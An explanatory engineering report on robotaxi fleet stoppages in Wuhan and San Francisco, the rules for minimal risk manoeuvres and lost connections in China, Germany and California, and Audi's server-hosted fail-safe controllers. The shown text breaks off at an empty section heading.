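On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, in central China, and could not drive on. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. Neither the police nor Baidu has publicly confirmed this cause. If the article is right, the cars lost a remote service and then stopped where they were, as their designers had intended.

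### The evening of 31 March

Police received the first reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some of the cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, 2026). A traffic officer quoted by Reuters said 100 or more cars had stopped, while 凤凰网 gives 80 to 100. Caixin puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, so the fault probably stopped only about a tenth of it, though it may have stopped a larger share of the cars on the road that evening.

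Some passengers got out quickly. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of one whose car set off jerkily, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The passenger then opened the door and left.

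*消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that one passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended each call, and the passenger got an answer from the customer hotline only after more than 20 calls. Passengers told Internet Info Agency (2026) that the app still showed their trips as running normally. One passenger waited on an elevated road for almost two hours, until the traffic police arrived. Reuters reported that the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out, since on an elevated road that meant standing among moving cars.

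The police reported no injuries, but there were rear-end collisions. Nobody has published an official count of them. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang mentions online videos of other vehicles running into the stopped taxis, and 凤凰网 reports several such crashes.

### Suspension and a partial return

On 1 April, Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. The national government also acted a few weeks later (Gioino, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), it stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. Companies could not expand their fleets or start new test projects. Apollo Go's fault therefore also held back its competitors Pony AI and WeRide.

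Reports conflict about the return to service. On 9 July, 凤凰网 reported that most of the cars were still standing under covers in remote car parks. Six days later, 김 (2026) wrote in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* that Baidu was resuming service in stages. In early August, users could order rides in three outer districts, but FintecDaily found that users in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car. In November, the Wuhan authorities told a resident that Apollo Go was running road tests to prepare for a gradual return of commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). The August rides may have been part of a limited trial, which would reconcile these reports, but that is a guess.

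### What is known about the cause

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a term that could cover a fault in a server, in a network or in the cars themselves. They called this finding preliminary and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

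凤凰网 gives a much more specific account but names no source for it. Experts consulted by Internet Info Agency also suspected a broken communication link. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought something unexpected had triggered the cars' safety self-check, and compared the case to the Waymo cars that stopped in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. These are outside opinions, apparently formed without access to Baidu's data. The agent who spoke of a network fault worked for Apollo Go, but may have been repeating a standard explanation. City News Service contacted another agent, who knew nothing of a wider problem (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

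The passengers' accounts help a little in judging the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Would more replicas have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network failed | Many cars stopped at once, and an agent blamed the network | At least one emergency call from a car got through | No, but a second mobile operator might have |
| Baidu's cloud platform failed | Many cars stopped at once, and the app showed outdated trips | Most of the fleet apparently did not stop | Yes, unless the same fault affected them all |
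| Faulty software or data on the cars | The screen reported a fault in the driving system | The agent blamed the network | No |

None of this evidence is strong. For example, the emergency button may use a different connection from the driving software, and a cloud fault may affect only the cars assigned to certain servers. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether a system like FogROS2-FT would have prevented the stoppage, though it does show how many people a single fault can affect when a fleet shares software and servers.

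### Minimal risk manoeuvres

Engineers classify automated driving by who has to deal with problems. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person in it must take over when asked. A level 4 car also drives only under certain conditions, such as in a mapped part of a city, but needs nobody to take over. If it cannot continue its trip, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a safe state.

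The simplest such manoeuvre is to brake. Better ones need more of the car to be working:

| Manoeuvre | What must still work on board | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | Brakes | The car may leave its lane in a bend, and traffic behind may hit it |
| Stop within the lane | Brakes, steering and lane detection | Traffic behind may hit it |
| Pull over to the edge | The same, plus detection of vehicles beside and behind | It may hit another car while changing lanes, or find no room at the edge |
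| Drive to a safe area | Almost everything needed for normal driving | It travels further with a fault |

Where a car should stop depends on what has failed. A car with a damaged steering motor may have to stop in its lane, but one that has lost only its connection still has its sensors, computer, steering and brakes, so it should be able to drive to a safe area. If losing the connection stopped the cars in Wuhan, either they needed the cloud for part of their normal driving or their software treated a lost connection as a more serious fault.

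When a car loses its link, its operator cannot see where it is, talk to the passengers or tell it that the police have closed a road. These are good reasons not to let it drive on indefinitely, but losing the link does not normally become dangerous within a second, as losing a front camera might. A watchdog could give the car several minutes to leave a main road and let its passengers out, and prevent it from accepting another trip.

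### One stopped car and a hundred

Stopping in lane can be sensible for a single car. If its sensors disagree about what is ahead, driving another hundred metres could kill somebody. On a slow street, other drivers can see the stopped car and go round it. But when dozens of cars stop together, they can create a new danger for a whole city, according to an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that 김 cites.

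The danger from even one stopped car depends on the road. Suppose a lorry hides a stopped taxi from the driver behind the lorry until the taxi is 44 metres ahead, which is two seconds away at 80 kilometres an hour. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 33 metres before it begins to brake. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it would need another 41 metres to stop, but only 11 remain, so it hits the taxi at about 68 kilometres an hour. At 30 kilometres an hour, the same driver would stop after about 18 metres. An elevated road may also have no free space beside the lane for a driver to swerve into, and no safe place for a passenger who gets out to stand.

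A fleet is also vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one fault stops many taxis at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 taxis stops in its lane once in every 1,000 hours of driving, independently of the others, and that a crew needs half an hour to remove it. The city would average one stop an hour, usually with no more than one taxi stopped at a time, and a few crews could manage. If a shared fault stopped 100 taxis at once, ten crews would need five hours to remove them all, and probably longer because the stopped taxis would block the roads the crews have to use. A telephone line with enough staff for one emergency call an hour also could not handle 100 calls within a few minutes, which may be why some passengers in Wuhan could not get through.

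Safety assessments that consider only how often one car stops and how dangerous each stop is would miss the risk of one fault stopping many cars. The operator also needs to estimate how many cars could stop together and whether they could all get off the road without help.

### China's mandatory standard

China's first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, deals with where a car may stop. From 1 July 2027 it applies to passenger and goods vehicles equipped with such systems, but it does not cover automated parking. The standard was not a response to the Wuhan stoppage, since work on it began in 2025, according to 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026). IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice from a compliance firm, described its scope on 26 March 2026, five days before the stoppage. The industry ministry completed a near-final draft in June and invited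 comments from 17 to 24 June, as 许 (2026) reported in *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见*. The authorities issued the standard on 30 July.

The standard requires a driving system to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver. 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, interviewed Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, about minimal risk manoeuvres. A level 3 car should stop at the side of the road without obstructing traffic. A level 4 car should reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, which Sun called a higher requirement. A taxi standing in the fast lane of an elevated road does not meet the level 4 requirement. But Sun described the safe area as the goal of the manoeuvre, which leaves open what a car may do if it cannot reach one.

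Sun also said that a level 4 car must not depend on a driver inside it as a backup. That rule alone would still let the car depend on a remote person. According to 凤凰网, the June draft also required the driving system to find a reasonable course of action with its own on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and barred it from leaving the problem to remote staff. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) confirms that the final text covers remote assistance but does not mention this requirement, so we cannot confirm that it survived unchanged.

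The standard combines a review of the manufacturer's safety management and safety records with tests of the vehicle. An inspector could switch off a car's modem on a test track and watch whether the car finds a safe place to stop. That would test the on-board software well, but it would not reveal that 100 cars depend on the same server. Inspectors could discover that only by reviewing the manufacturer's records, if they ask for that information.

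A separate revision of China's road traffic law would let the authorities suspend an automated driving function that endangers traffic, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). It would also hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the function is active. The revision had its first reading in August 2026 and is not yet law. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, presents the revision as a result of the Wuhan stoppage. The stoppage is at best part of the reason, because the public security ministry had already proposed revising the same law in 2021.

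### Rules elsewhere

In October 2026, Shanghai adopted more practical rules for driverless vehicles being tested or demonstrated on its roads. A vehicle that cannot continue must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the operator must send staff to it within 15 minutes. Each vehicle must normally have its own remote safety officer, but with special permission one officer can cover three vehicles. If 100 cars stopped, the operator would have at least 34 officers to deal with them, many more than if each officer looked after dozens of cars. But if the link itself had failed, the officers could not connect to any of the cars, and the operator would need enough people on the streets to attend to all 100.

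In June 2026 the United Nations adopted a global technical regulation for automated driving, GTR No. 26, which has a companion, UN Regulation No. 185, under a separate treaty. China's industry ministry says GB 44721-2026 covers all the core technical requirements of the global regulation and adds national ones. Sun told 唐 that the Chinese requirements for level 3 and level 4 cars are more detailed, citing a test with electric bicycles, but did not mention any difference in how the Chinese and UN rules deal with lost connections. The UN rules may also change, because in November 2026 China, the United States, the European Union and four other countries proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

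Germany has had an explicit rule on lost connections since 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles. If the radio link to the vehicle's technical supervisor breaks, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk state. The Act defines this as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The supervisor is a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre, but does not have to watch it all the time.

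The German rule and the reported Chinese draft both require the car to keep itself safe when it loses its connection, but the German rule makes it stop, while under the Chinese wording driving on to the destination might count as a reasonable course of action. The German rule ensures that no car drives for long without supervision. However, in a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal, which cut off many mobile users, all the driverless cars in a region might have to stop within a short time. Whether this led to a stoppage like the one in Wuhan would depend on how many of them found a place off the road.

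In the United States, the industry consortium AVSC (2023) has published a recommended practice, which is not law. It describes remote assistance as guidance or suggestions from a person who does not directly control the vehicle. If a car in such a system loses its connection, it can no longer receive advice, but it should still be able to reach a safe state by itself.

### Cost, and the failure of the on-board computer

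A car that can always reach a safe area costs more than one that can only brake. It needs enough computing power to drive without the cloud, and probably backups for its main parts. Gu Gongyao, a vice-president of the driving-software company Momenta, welcomed the standard but told 经济参考报 that it would make compliance harder for the whole industry. The margin for extra equipment may be small. Baidu cut the price of its sixth-generation taxi by 60 per cent to 204,600 yuan, and in 2025 it reported that a car in Wuhan earned enough to cover its direct operating costs, which exclude the company's other costs, according to 虎嗅网.

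The stoppage was also expensive. If a fallback computer and its sensors cost 10,000 yuan per car, about 5 per cent of the taxi's price, fitting them to 1,000 cars would cost 10 million yuan. FintecDaily puts the peak at 20 rides per car per day. At that rate, 1,000 cars would have made 2.4 million trips in the four months without service and, at only 10 yuan a trip, taken in 24 million yuan. The comparison is rough because the cars were not always that busy, parked cars cost less to run, and the real price of the equipment could be much higher. Still, the income lost in one long suspension could be in the same range as the cost of preventing it, even without counting the effect on other cities.

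The harder objection is that a car whose on-board computer has failed cannot look for a safe area, even if a rule requires it to. To do so, it needs a second computer with its own power supply and access to enough sensors, steering and brakes to drive for a short time. If the next exit from an elevated road is two kilometres away, the car must drive for three minutes at 40 kilometres an hour. It must therefore be fail-operational, which is more demanding than being fail-safe.

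A second, identical computer protects against a broken chip, but not against a software error that both computers share, as with the two controllers in Google's London data centre. An error in an update could disable both computers in every car at once. The fallback computer should therefore run different, simpler software, and the operator should not update both computers at the same time. Simpler software may be enough because the car only has to leave the road slowly, not complete the trip.

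A cheaper protection is for the main computer to send a short path to the edge of the road to a small separate controller several times a second. If the main computer failed, the controller would brake while following the last path it had received. From 80 kilometres an hour, a moderate stop at 3 metres per second squared takes about seven seconds and 82 metres. The car could not detect new obstacles over that distance, so this is riskier than having a working second computer. On an elevated road without a shoulder, there may be no such path, and the car would still stop in its lane.

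Cars must therefore still be able to stop in lane as a last resort. The rules can limit how often this happens by requiring the manufacturer to show which faults lead to it. A lost connection should not be one of them, because the car still has everything it needs to pull over. When a car does stop in lane, the operator needs a way to warn approaching traffic and reach the passengers without relying on the cloud platform that the cars use.

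## Waymo's backlog of help requests in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, three months before the Wuhan stoppage, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at dark traffic lights. The cars could cross such junctions by themselves and did so thousands of times that day. But in some cases they first sent Waymo's staff a request for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

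### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, according to the power company's figures in Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes turns to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's 23 December post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

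Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. At about 5 p.m. help requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to move it. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 of these manual retrievals. It confuses stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since each car made about two such stops on average. Some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the number of cars that waited for a confirmation is unknown.

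*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

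These records also cast some doubt on Waymo's timeline. The company reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but at about 2:20 p.m. one of its cars was in the way of firefighters at the substation. Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new rides but did not move the cars that were already stuck.

### How remote assistance works

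Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared remote assistance to phoning a friend. When the driving software is unsure about a situation, it sends a question to a human agent, whose advice it can accept or reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

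A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. For a car standing at a junction, this delay hardly matters compared with the time the request waits for a free agent.

All the software needed to cross a dark junction ran on board the cars. But Waymo had programmed them to wait for an agent's answer after sending a help request, so a waiting car depended on a remote service as much as if its driving software had been in the cloud. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

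A time limit on waiting for a remote agent would have removed this dependence. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists Waymo among those whose cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot communicate with an agent in time. In San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars waited at junctions instead.

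A level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe state without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, argues that level 3 may be the more accurate label for a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

### Whether the mobile network was slow too

Waymo's explanations differ on whether connection problems contributed to the delays. On 22 December a spokesperson wrote that the scale of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). Waymo's post the next day and its January filing mention only the number of requests. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks and that outside experts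 suspected the cars had lost contact with staff. Some connections were therefore probably slow, but nobody has published how many requests this delayed.

The published numbers do not fully account for the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place between the start of the outage and the suspension, and every one had produced a request, agents would have received about 24 requests a minute. With 70 agents on duty, as in February, each would have had one request about every three minutes. A backlog could still have formed if the requests came in a sharp peak, if each took several minutes to answer, or if most agents were busy with other cities. The cars may also have sent many requests about traffic jams, or the network may have been slow.

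A second mobile operator or a satellite link can help if a slow network causes the backlog, but not if there are too few agents.

### How the queue grows

The numbers in this example are invented. A fleet of 6,000 cars normally sends 50 requests a minute, or one per car every two hours. Forty agents each answer two a minute, so together they can handle 80 a minute. If the cars send their requests independently, more than 80 will arrive in the same minute only about once every three weeks, and the agents will soon catch up.

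A blackout then doubles the rate to 100 a minute. The agents fall behind by 20 requests every minute, and after 30 minutes the number of waiting cars is

(100 − 80) × 30 = 600

At 80 answers a minute, the last car in the queue waits 600/80 = 7.5 minutes. If new requests then return to 50 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 30 cars a minute, so the agents need another 20 minutes to clear it.

The calculation leaves out that a waiting car sends no further requests. In a fleet of this size, that would reduce the backlog after half an hour from 600 cars to about 470. Other effects increase it. If confusing scenes make each answer take 40 seconds instead of 30, the agents can handle only 60 requests a minute, and the simple calculation gives 1,200 waiting cars. Stopped cars can also lengthen the backlog by blocking each other. Smith saw some robotaxis doing this in pictures of the blackout, and suspected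 that poor handling of the queue had made the delays spiral, but called this speculation.

A shared fault can take down several cloud replicas at once. During an event like the blackout, the servers may all be running, but thousands of cars need them at the same time. Staffing based on an average day does not allow for this.

### What shortens the queue

Extra servers do not help, because there are too few people to answer the requests. Even if software answered them, FogROS2-FT's style of replication would not help, because every replica receives every request. If one server can handle 80 requests a minute and receives 100, its copy receives the same 100 and falls behind just as fast. Dividing the requests between the two servers would double the capacity, but if one then failed, the other would be overloaded.

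The table applies several changes to the invented example. It assumes that the dark signals cause all the additional requests.

| Change | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Longest wait | Decisions without a human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 7.5 minutes | none |
| Twice as many servers | 600 | 7.5 minutes | none |
| 50 per cent more agents | almost none | seconds | none |
| Most urgent tenth of requests first | 600 | seconds if urgent, otherwise 8.6 minutes | none |
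| Car decides after 30 seconds | about 50 | 30 seconds | 20 a minute |
| No requests about dark signals | almost none | seconds | 50 a minute |

Adding agents solves the problem without giving up any checks, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. An operator also cannot know how large the next surge will be. If the rate quadrupled to 200 requests a minute, 60 agents would fall behind too. Sharing agents between cities helps with a local blackout, as long as the other cities are quiet.

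Ranking the requests does less harm without reducing the number of cars waiting. The operator has to consider the cars together to rank them well. Smith criticises treating each car as an independent unit, because one car may have to move before the five behind it can. In a simple queue, agents might answer those five first, while they are still blocked. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had created a system for setting priorities.

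Waymo's main change reduces the number of help requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out and tell its cars. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In December, Waymo suspended the service almost an hour after the surge. In the example, responding after ten minutes instead of 30 would leave 200 cars waiting instead of 600.

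### Criticism and new rules

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure entirely foreseeable. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that this was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. A backup centre would help if the main one lost its connection, but it would shorten a queue like this one only if it added agents. Both experts want companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. That would address the backlog more directly, because larger fleets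 produce larger surges of requests.

Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run the city's transport agency, said on KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis* that one reason the problem had persisted was that the industry had defined safety as avoiding collisions. By that definition, he said, a car does best to stop wherever it is. The city had been asking companies for six years what their cars would do after an earthquake, and the companies had answered that the cars would stop and wait for rescue.

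Waymo replied that the blackout was a novel challenge and that its cars had handled the great majority of dark signals correctly. At a conference with the utilities commission on 9 January, it refused to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It published the number three weeks later but argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules. It also opposed a fixed response time for passenger support, because staffing needs change as a fleet grows. At the March hearing, it took full responsibility for "communication gaps" that evening.

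San Francisco asked state regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on where and for how long cars stop. On 28 April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules, whose emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The rules also set training standards for remote assistants and require reports on immobilised vehicles (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The 30-second limit would have prevented the 53-minute call, but it does not apply to requests for help from the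 cars.

Stopped Waymo cars continued to cause trouble after the blackout. The mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because several cars could not get through flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). An instruction about dark traffic lights does not help a car on a flooded street, so the operator also needs a general rule for cars that get no reply to their help requests.

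### The cost of asking less

If cars no longer request help with dark signals during a blackout, they lose a human check when the streets are most confusing. Brad Templeton, who once worked at Waymo, suggested on KQED that the requests multiplied because human drivers had stopped following the four-way-stop rules. Without that help, a car has to predict by itself what these drivers will do.

How much this reduces safety depends on how often an agent would have corrected the car. Outsiders cannot estimate that because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene. Waymo could check its records from 20 December to see how often an agent advised a car against crossing. Agents can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, although the software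 is supposed to be able to reject bad advice.

Marking a region as blacked out also depends on the network. If the mobile masts fail along with the traffic lights, a car may never receive the message that there is a blackout, and would still wait for an answer that cannot arrive. An on-board time limit works without any message. When it expires, the car could turn right or pull over rather than cross the junction, since these moves usually require less certainty about what other drivers will do.

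## Factory machines whose safety logic runs on a server

The carmaker Audi runs the safety logic of some robots in a data centre kilometres away, which is the strongest counterexample to the idea that every safety function has to run on board. Audi relies on a timer in certified factory equipment that limits how long the equipment waits. Some Waymo cars waited at dark junctions because they had no such timer.

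### What Audi runs, and where

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that switches the parts of a machine on and off in the right order. In a robot cell, a fenced area where robots weld or assemble, a fail-safe PLC also reads the emergency-stop buttons, gate switches and light curtains (rows of light beams that detect a person stepping through), and uses these signals to control whether the robots may move. The PLC is normally a box next to the cell, but a virtual PLC does the same job as software on an ordinary server.

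Siemens sells a fail-safe virtual controller, the Simatic S7-1500V F. According to Automation World's *Failsafe Virtual PLC* (2025), TÜV, a German testing organisation, has approved it for safety functions up to SIL 3, the second-highest level in the standard IEC 61508. The server needs no special hardware. Siemens calls the controller the first such product on the market, but a competitor, CODESYS (2025), announced TÜV certification for its own in January 2025.

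In March 2025 Audi introduced Siemens's certified controllers in the body shop at Böllinger Höfe, where it builds the body of a Lamborghini. Audi tests new technology there because the plant makes relatively few cars. Virtual controllers have since moved into large-scale production of the A5 and A6 at Neckarsulm, where about 100 robots help make several hundred bodies a day, according to Audi. Audi does not say whether the Neckarsulm controllers also handle safety. Humphrey (2026), in *Building Audi's EC4P Platform for Shop Floor Virtualization*, a white paper that Audi partly sponsored, lists the fail-safe version for robot cells in body shops but names no plant. Safety logic therefore runs on servers in real production, but only the small-series use at Böllinger Höfe is certain.

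According to Humphrey, Audi keeps the servers in data centres 6 to 13 kilometres from the plants because they need cooling, controlled access and backup batteries. In Cisco's *Audi sets the pace for a next-level smart factory* (2025), Audi's project manager Sven Müller says that the robots' communication standards require an end-to-end delay of less than one millisecond, and that only a private cloud can achieve this. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the 26-kilometre round trip to the farthest data centre takes about 0.13 milliseconds, well within that limit.

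Most cloud robotics uses servers because large AI models do not fit on the robot. Audi's reason is also different. It wants fewer boxes on the factory floor and one place to update them, although safety logic would fit almost anywhere. A CODESYS data sheet lists 3.2 milliseconds for one run of a safety program with 192 connections on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists. A company with mobile robots would gain much less from moving this logic to a server, because each robot needs an on-board computer anyway.

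### Detecting a faulty processor

An ordinary server can miscalculate without crashing, for example when a memory fault changes a number. To catch such errors, many safety controllers use two processors that check each other. CODESYS's *Virtual safety controller according to IEC 61508 SIL3 without hardware binding* describes a method that needs only one processor. It runs the safety program twice, first with the original numbers and then with coded ones, and compares the results.

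A simple code multiplies every number by a constant, such as 1,009. The first run might add 3 and 4 to get 7, while the second adds 3,027 and 4,036 to get 7,063, which is 7 times 1,009. If a fault changes a digit in the second result, that result will no longer be 1,009 times the first and probably won't be divisible by 1,009. Running the program twice with the same numbers would be a weaker check, because a permanently damaged processor could make the same mistake both times.

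The CODESYS controller also needs a second, independent time source. If the server's only clock ran slow, every timer based on it would expire late, and the server could not detect this by itself.

Siemens used coded processing before it moved its controllers to servers. TÜV SÜD's *Report to the Certificate M6A 067803 0019 Rev. 00* (2019) covers Siemens's hardware controllers, which run coded processing on a single processor. Their operating system is not part of the safety system. Separate input and output modules, the electronics that connect the controller to sensors and motors, help detect the processor's faults. Humphrey describes the virtual controller as functionally equivalent to the hardware one. Siemens could move the controller to a server because the older design was already built for an unreliable processor and operating system.

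Comparing the results of the two runs does not protect against a mistake in the safety program. If the programmer forgot to connect one of the gates, both runs ignore that gate and their results match.

### Safety messages over an untrusted network

The standard IEC 61784-3 treats the network between a safety controller and a machine as a "black channel", whose cables, switches and software may lose, change, repeat or delay any message. The devices at each end must detect all such errors themselves. PROFIsafe is a widely used set of rules for doing this. *PROFIsafe and Virtualization* (Weber, 2024) reports that TÜV SÜD has confirmed that PROFIsafe also works with virtual controllers.

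Take a light curtain at the entrance to a robot cell. While nobody interrupts the beams, an input module in the cell keeps sending the server a 1, meaning "clear". The server runs the safety program and keeps sending a 1, meaning "the robot may move", to an output module in the cell. If someone steps through the curtain, both values change to 0. Each message carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, and each type of network error has its own countermeasure:

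| Error on the network | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|
| A fault changes the message | The checksum no longer matches |
| A message arrives twice, out of order or not at all | The sequence number is wrong |
| A message comes from the wrong device | The sender's identity is wrong |
| Messages arrive late or stop | The watchdog expires |

PROFIsafe does not need to send the full sequence number and identity with every message. Both ends already have the expected values and include them when they calculate the checksum, so a message with the wrong number or from the wrong sender fails the checksum test even if it arrived unaltered.

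The watchdog in the output module restarts only when a valid message with a new number arrives, so a faulty network switch that repeats an old "may move" message cannot keep the robot running. When the watchdog expires, the output module sets all its outputs to 0. The motor drives cut the current that produces torque, and springs close the brakes. All of this happens in the cell, without any message from the server.

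TÜV SÜD's approval of the hardware controllers holds only if 0 is the safe state. A robot arm with spring-loaded brakes meets this condition, but a drone in flight does not.

Lost sensor messages need more care. According to TÜV SÜD, the safety program then receives either zeros or substitute values chosen by the developer, who must also program the reaction. A 0 from a light curtain means someone may be in the way, so the robot stops. But a 0 from a speed sensor would mean the machine is already still, and a program that unlocks the gate at zero speed could then let a person in while the arm is moving. This is the same kind of error as treating FogROS2-FT's empty response as a clear path.

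The checksum protects against accidental errors but not against attackers, since anyone who knows the identities and the method can calculate a valid one. The network therefore needs separate protection. Audi divides its network into small segments so that each device can communicate only with approved partners, as Cisco's *How Audi is building an agile, resilient factory of the future* describes.

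### From sensor to standstill

The factory has to place the light curtain far enough from the robot that the arm stops before a person can reach it. The distance depends on the slowest possible reaction, including lost messages. For its virtual controller, CODESYS gives the formula

response time = 2 × watchdog time + 2 × program cycle

The watchdog time counts twice because messages can be lost on both parts of the route. If the curtain's message is lost, the server detects this only when its watchdog expires. If the server's stop message is also lost, the output module has to wait for a second watchdog to expire.

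With a watchdog of 20 milliseconds and a program that runs every 5 milliseconds, the formula gives 50 milliseconds. The other times in this example are assumptions:

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 15 ms |
| Messages and safety program | 50 ms |
| Output module and motor drives react | 15 ms |
| Arm brakes to a standstill | 420 ms |
| Total | 500 ms |

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in half a second. The curtain must be at least that far beyond the robot's reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm. The server and network account for only 8 of those 80 centimetres.

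A longer watchdog would avoid unnecessary stops but take up more floor space, because every extra 10 milliseconds puts the curtain 3.2 centimetres further from the robot. This matters when a backup controller has to take over. According to Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1500 Redundant Systems* (2020), a hardware controller standing by with the same data takes over in 50 milliseconds if the pair has its own connection for synchronisation and in 300 if it uses the factory network. To keep the robot moving through a 300-millisecond switchover, the factory would have to lengthen the watchdog from 20 to about 320 milliseconds and move the curtain almost a metre further away. With the faster pair, the extra distance would be 16 centimetres.

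### How rarely a safety function may fail

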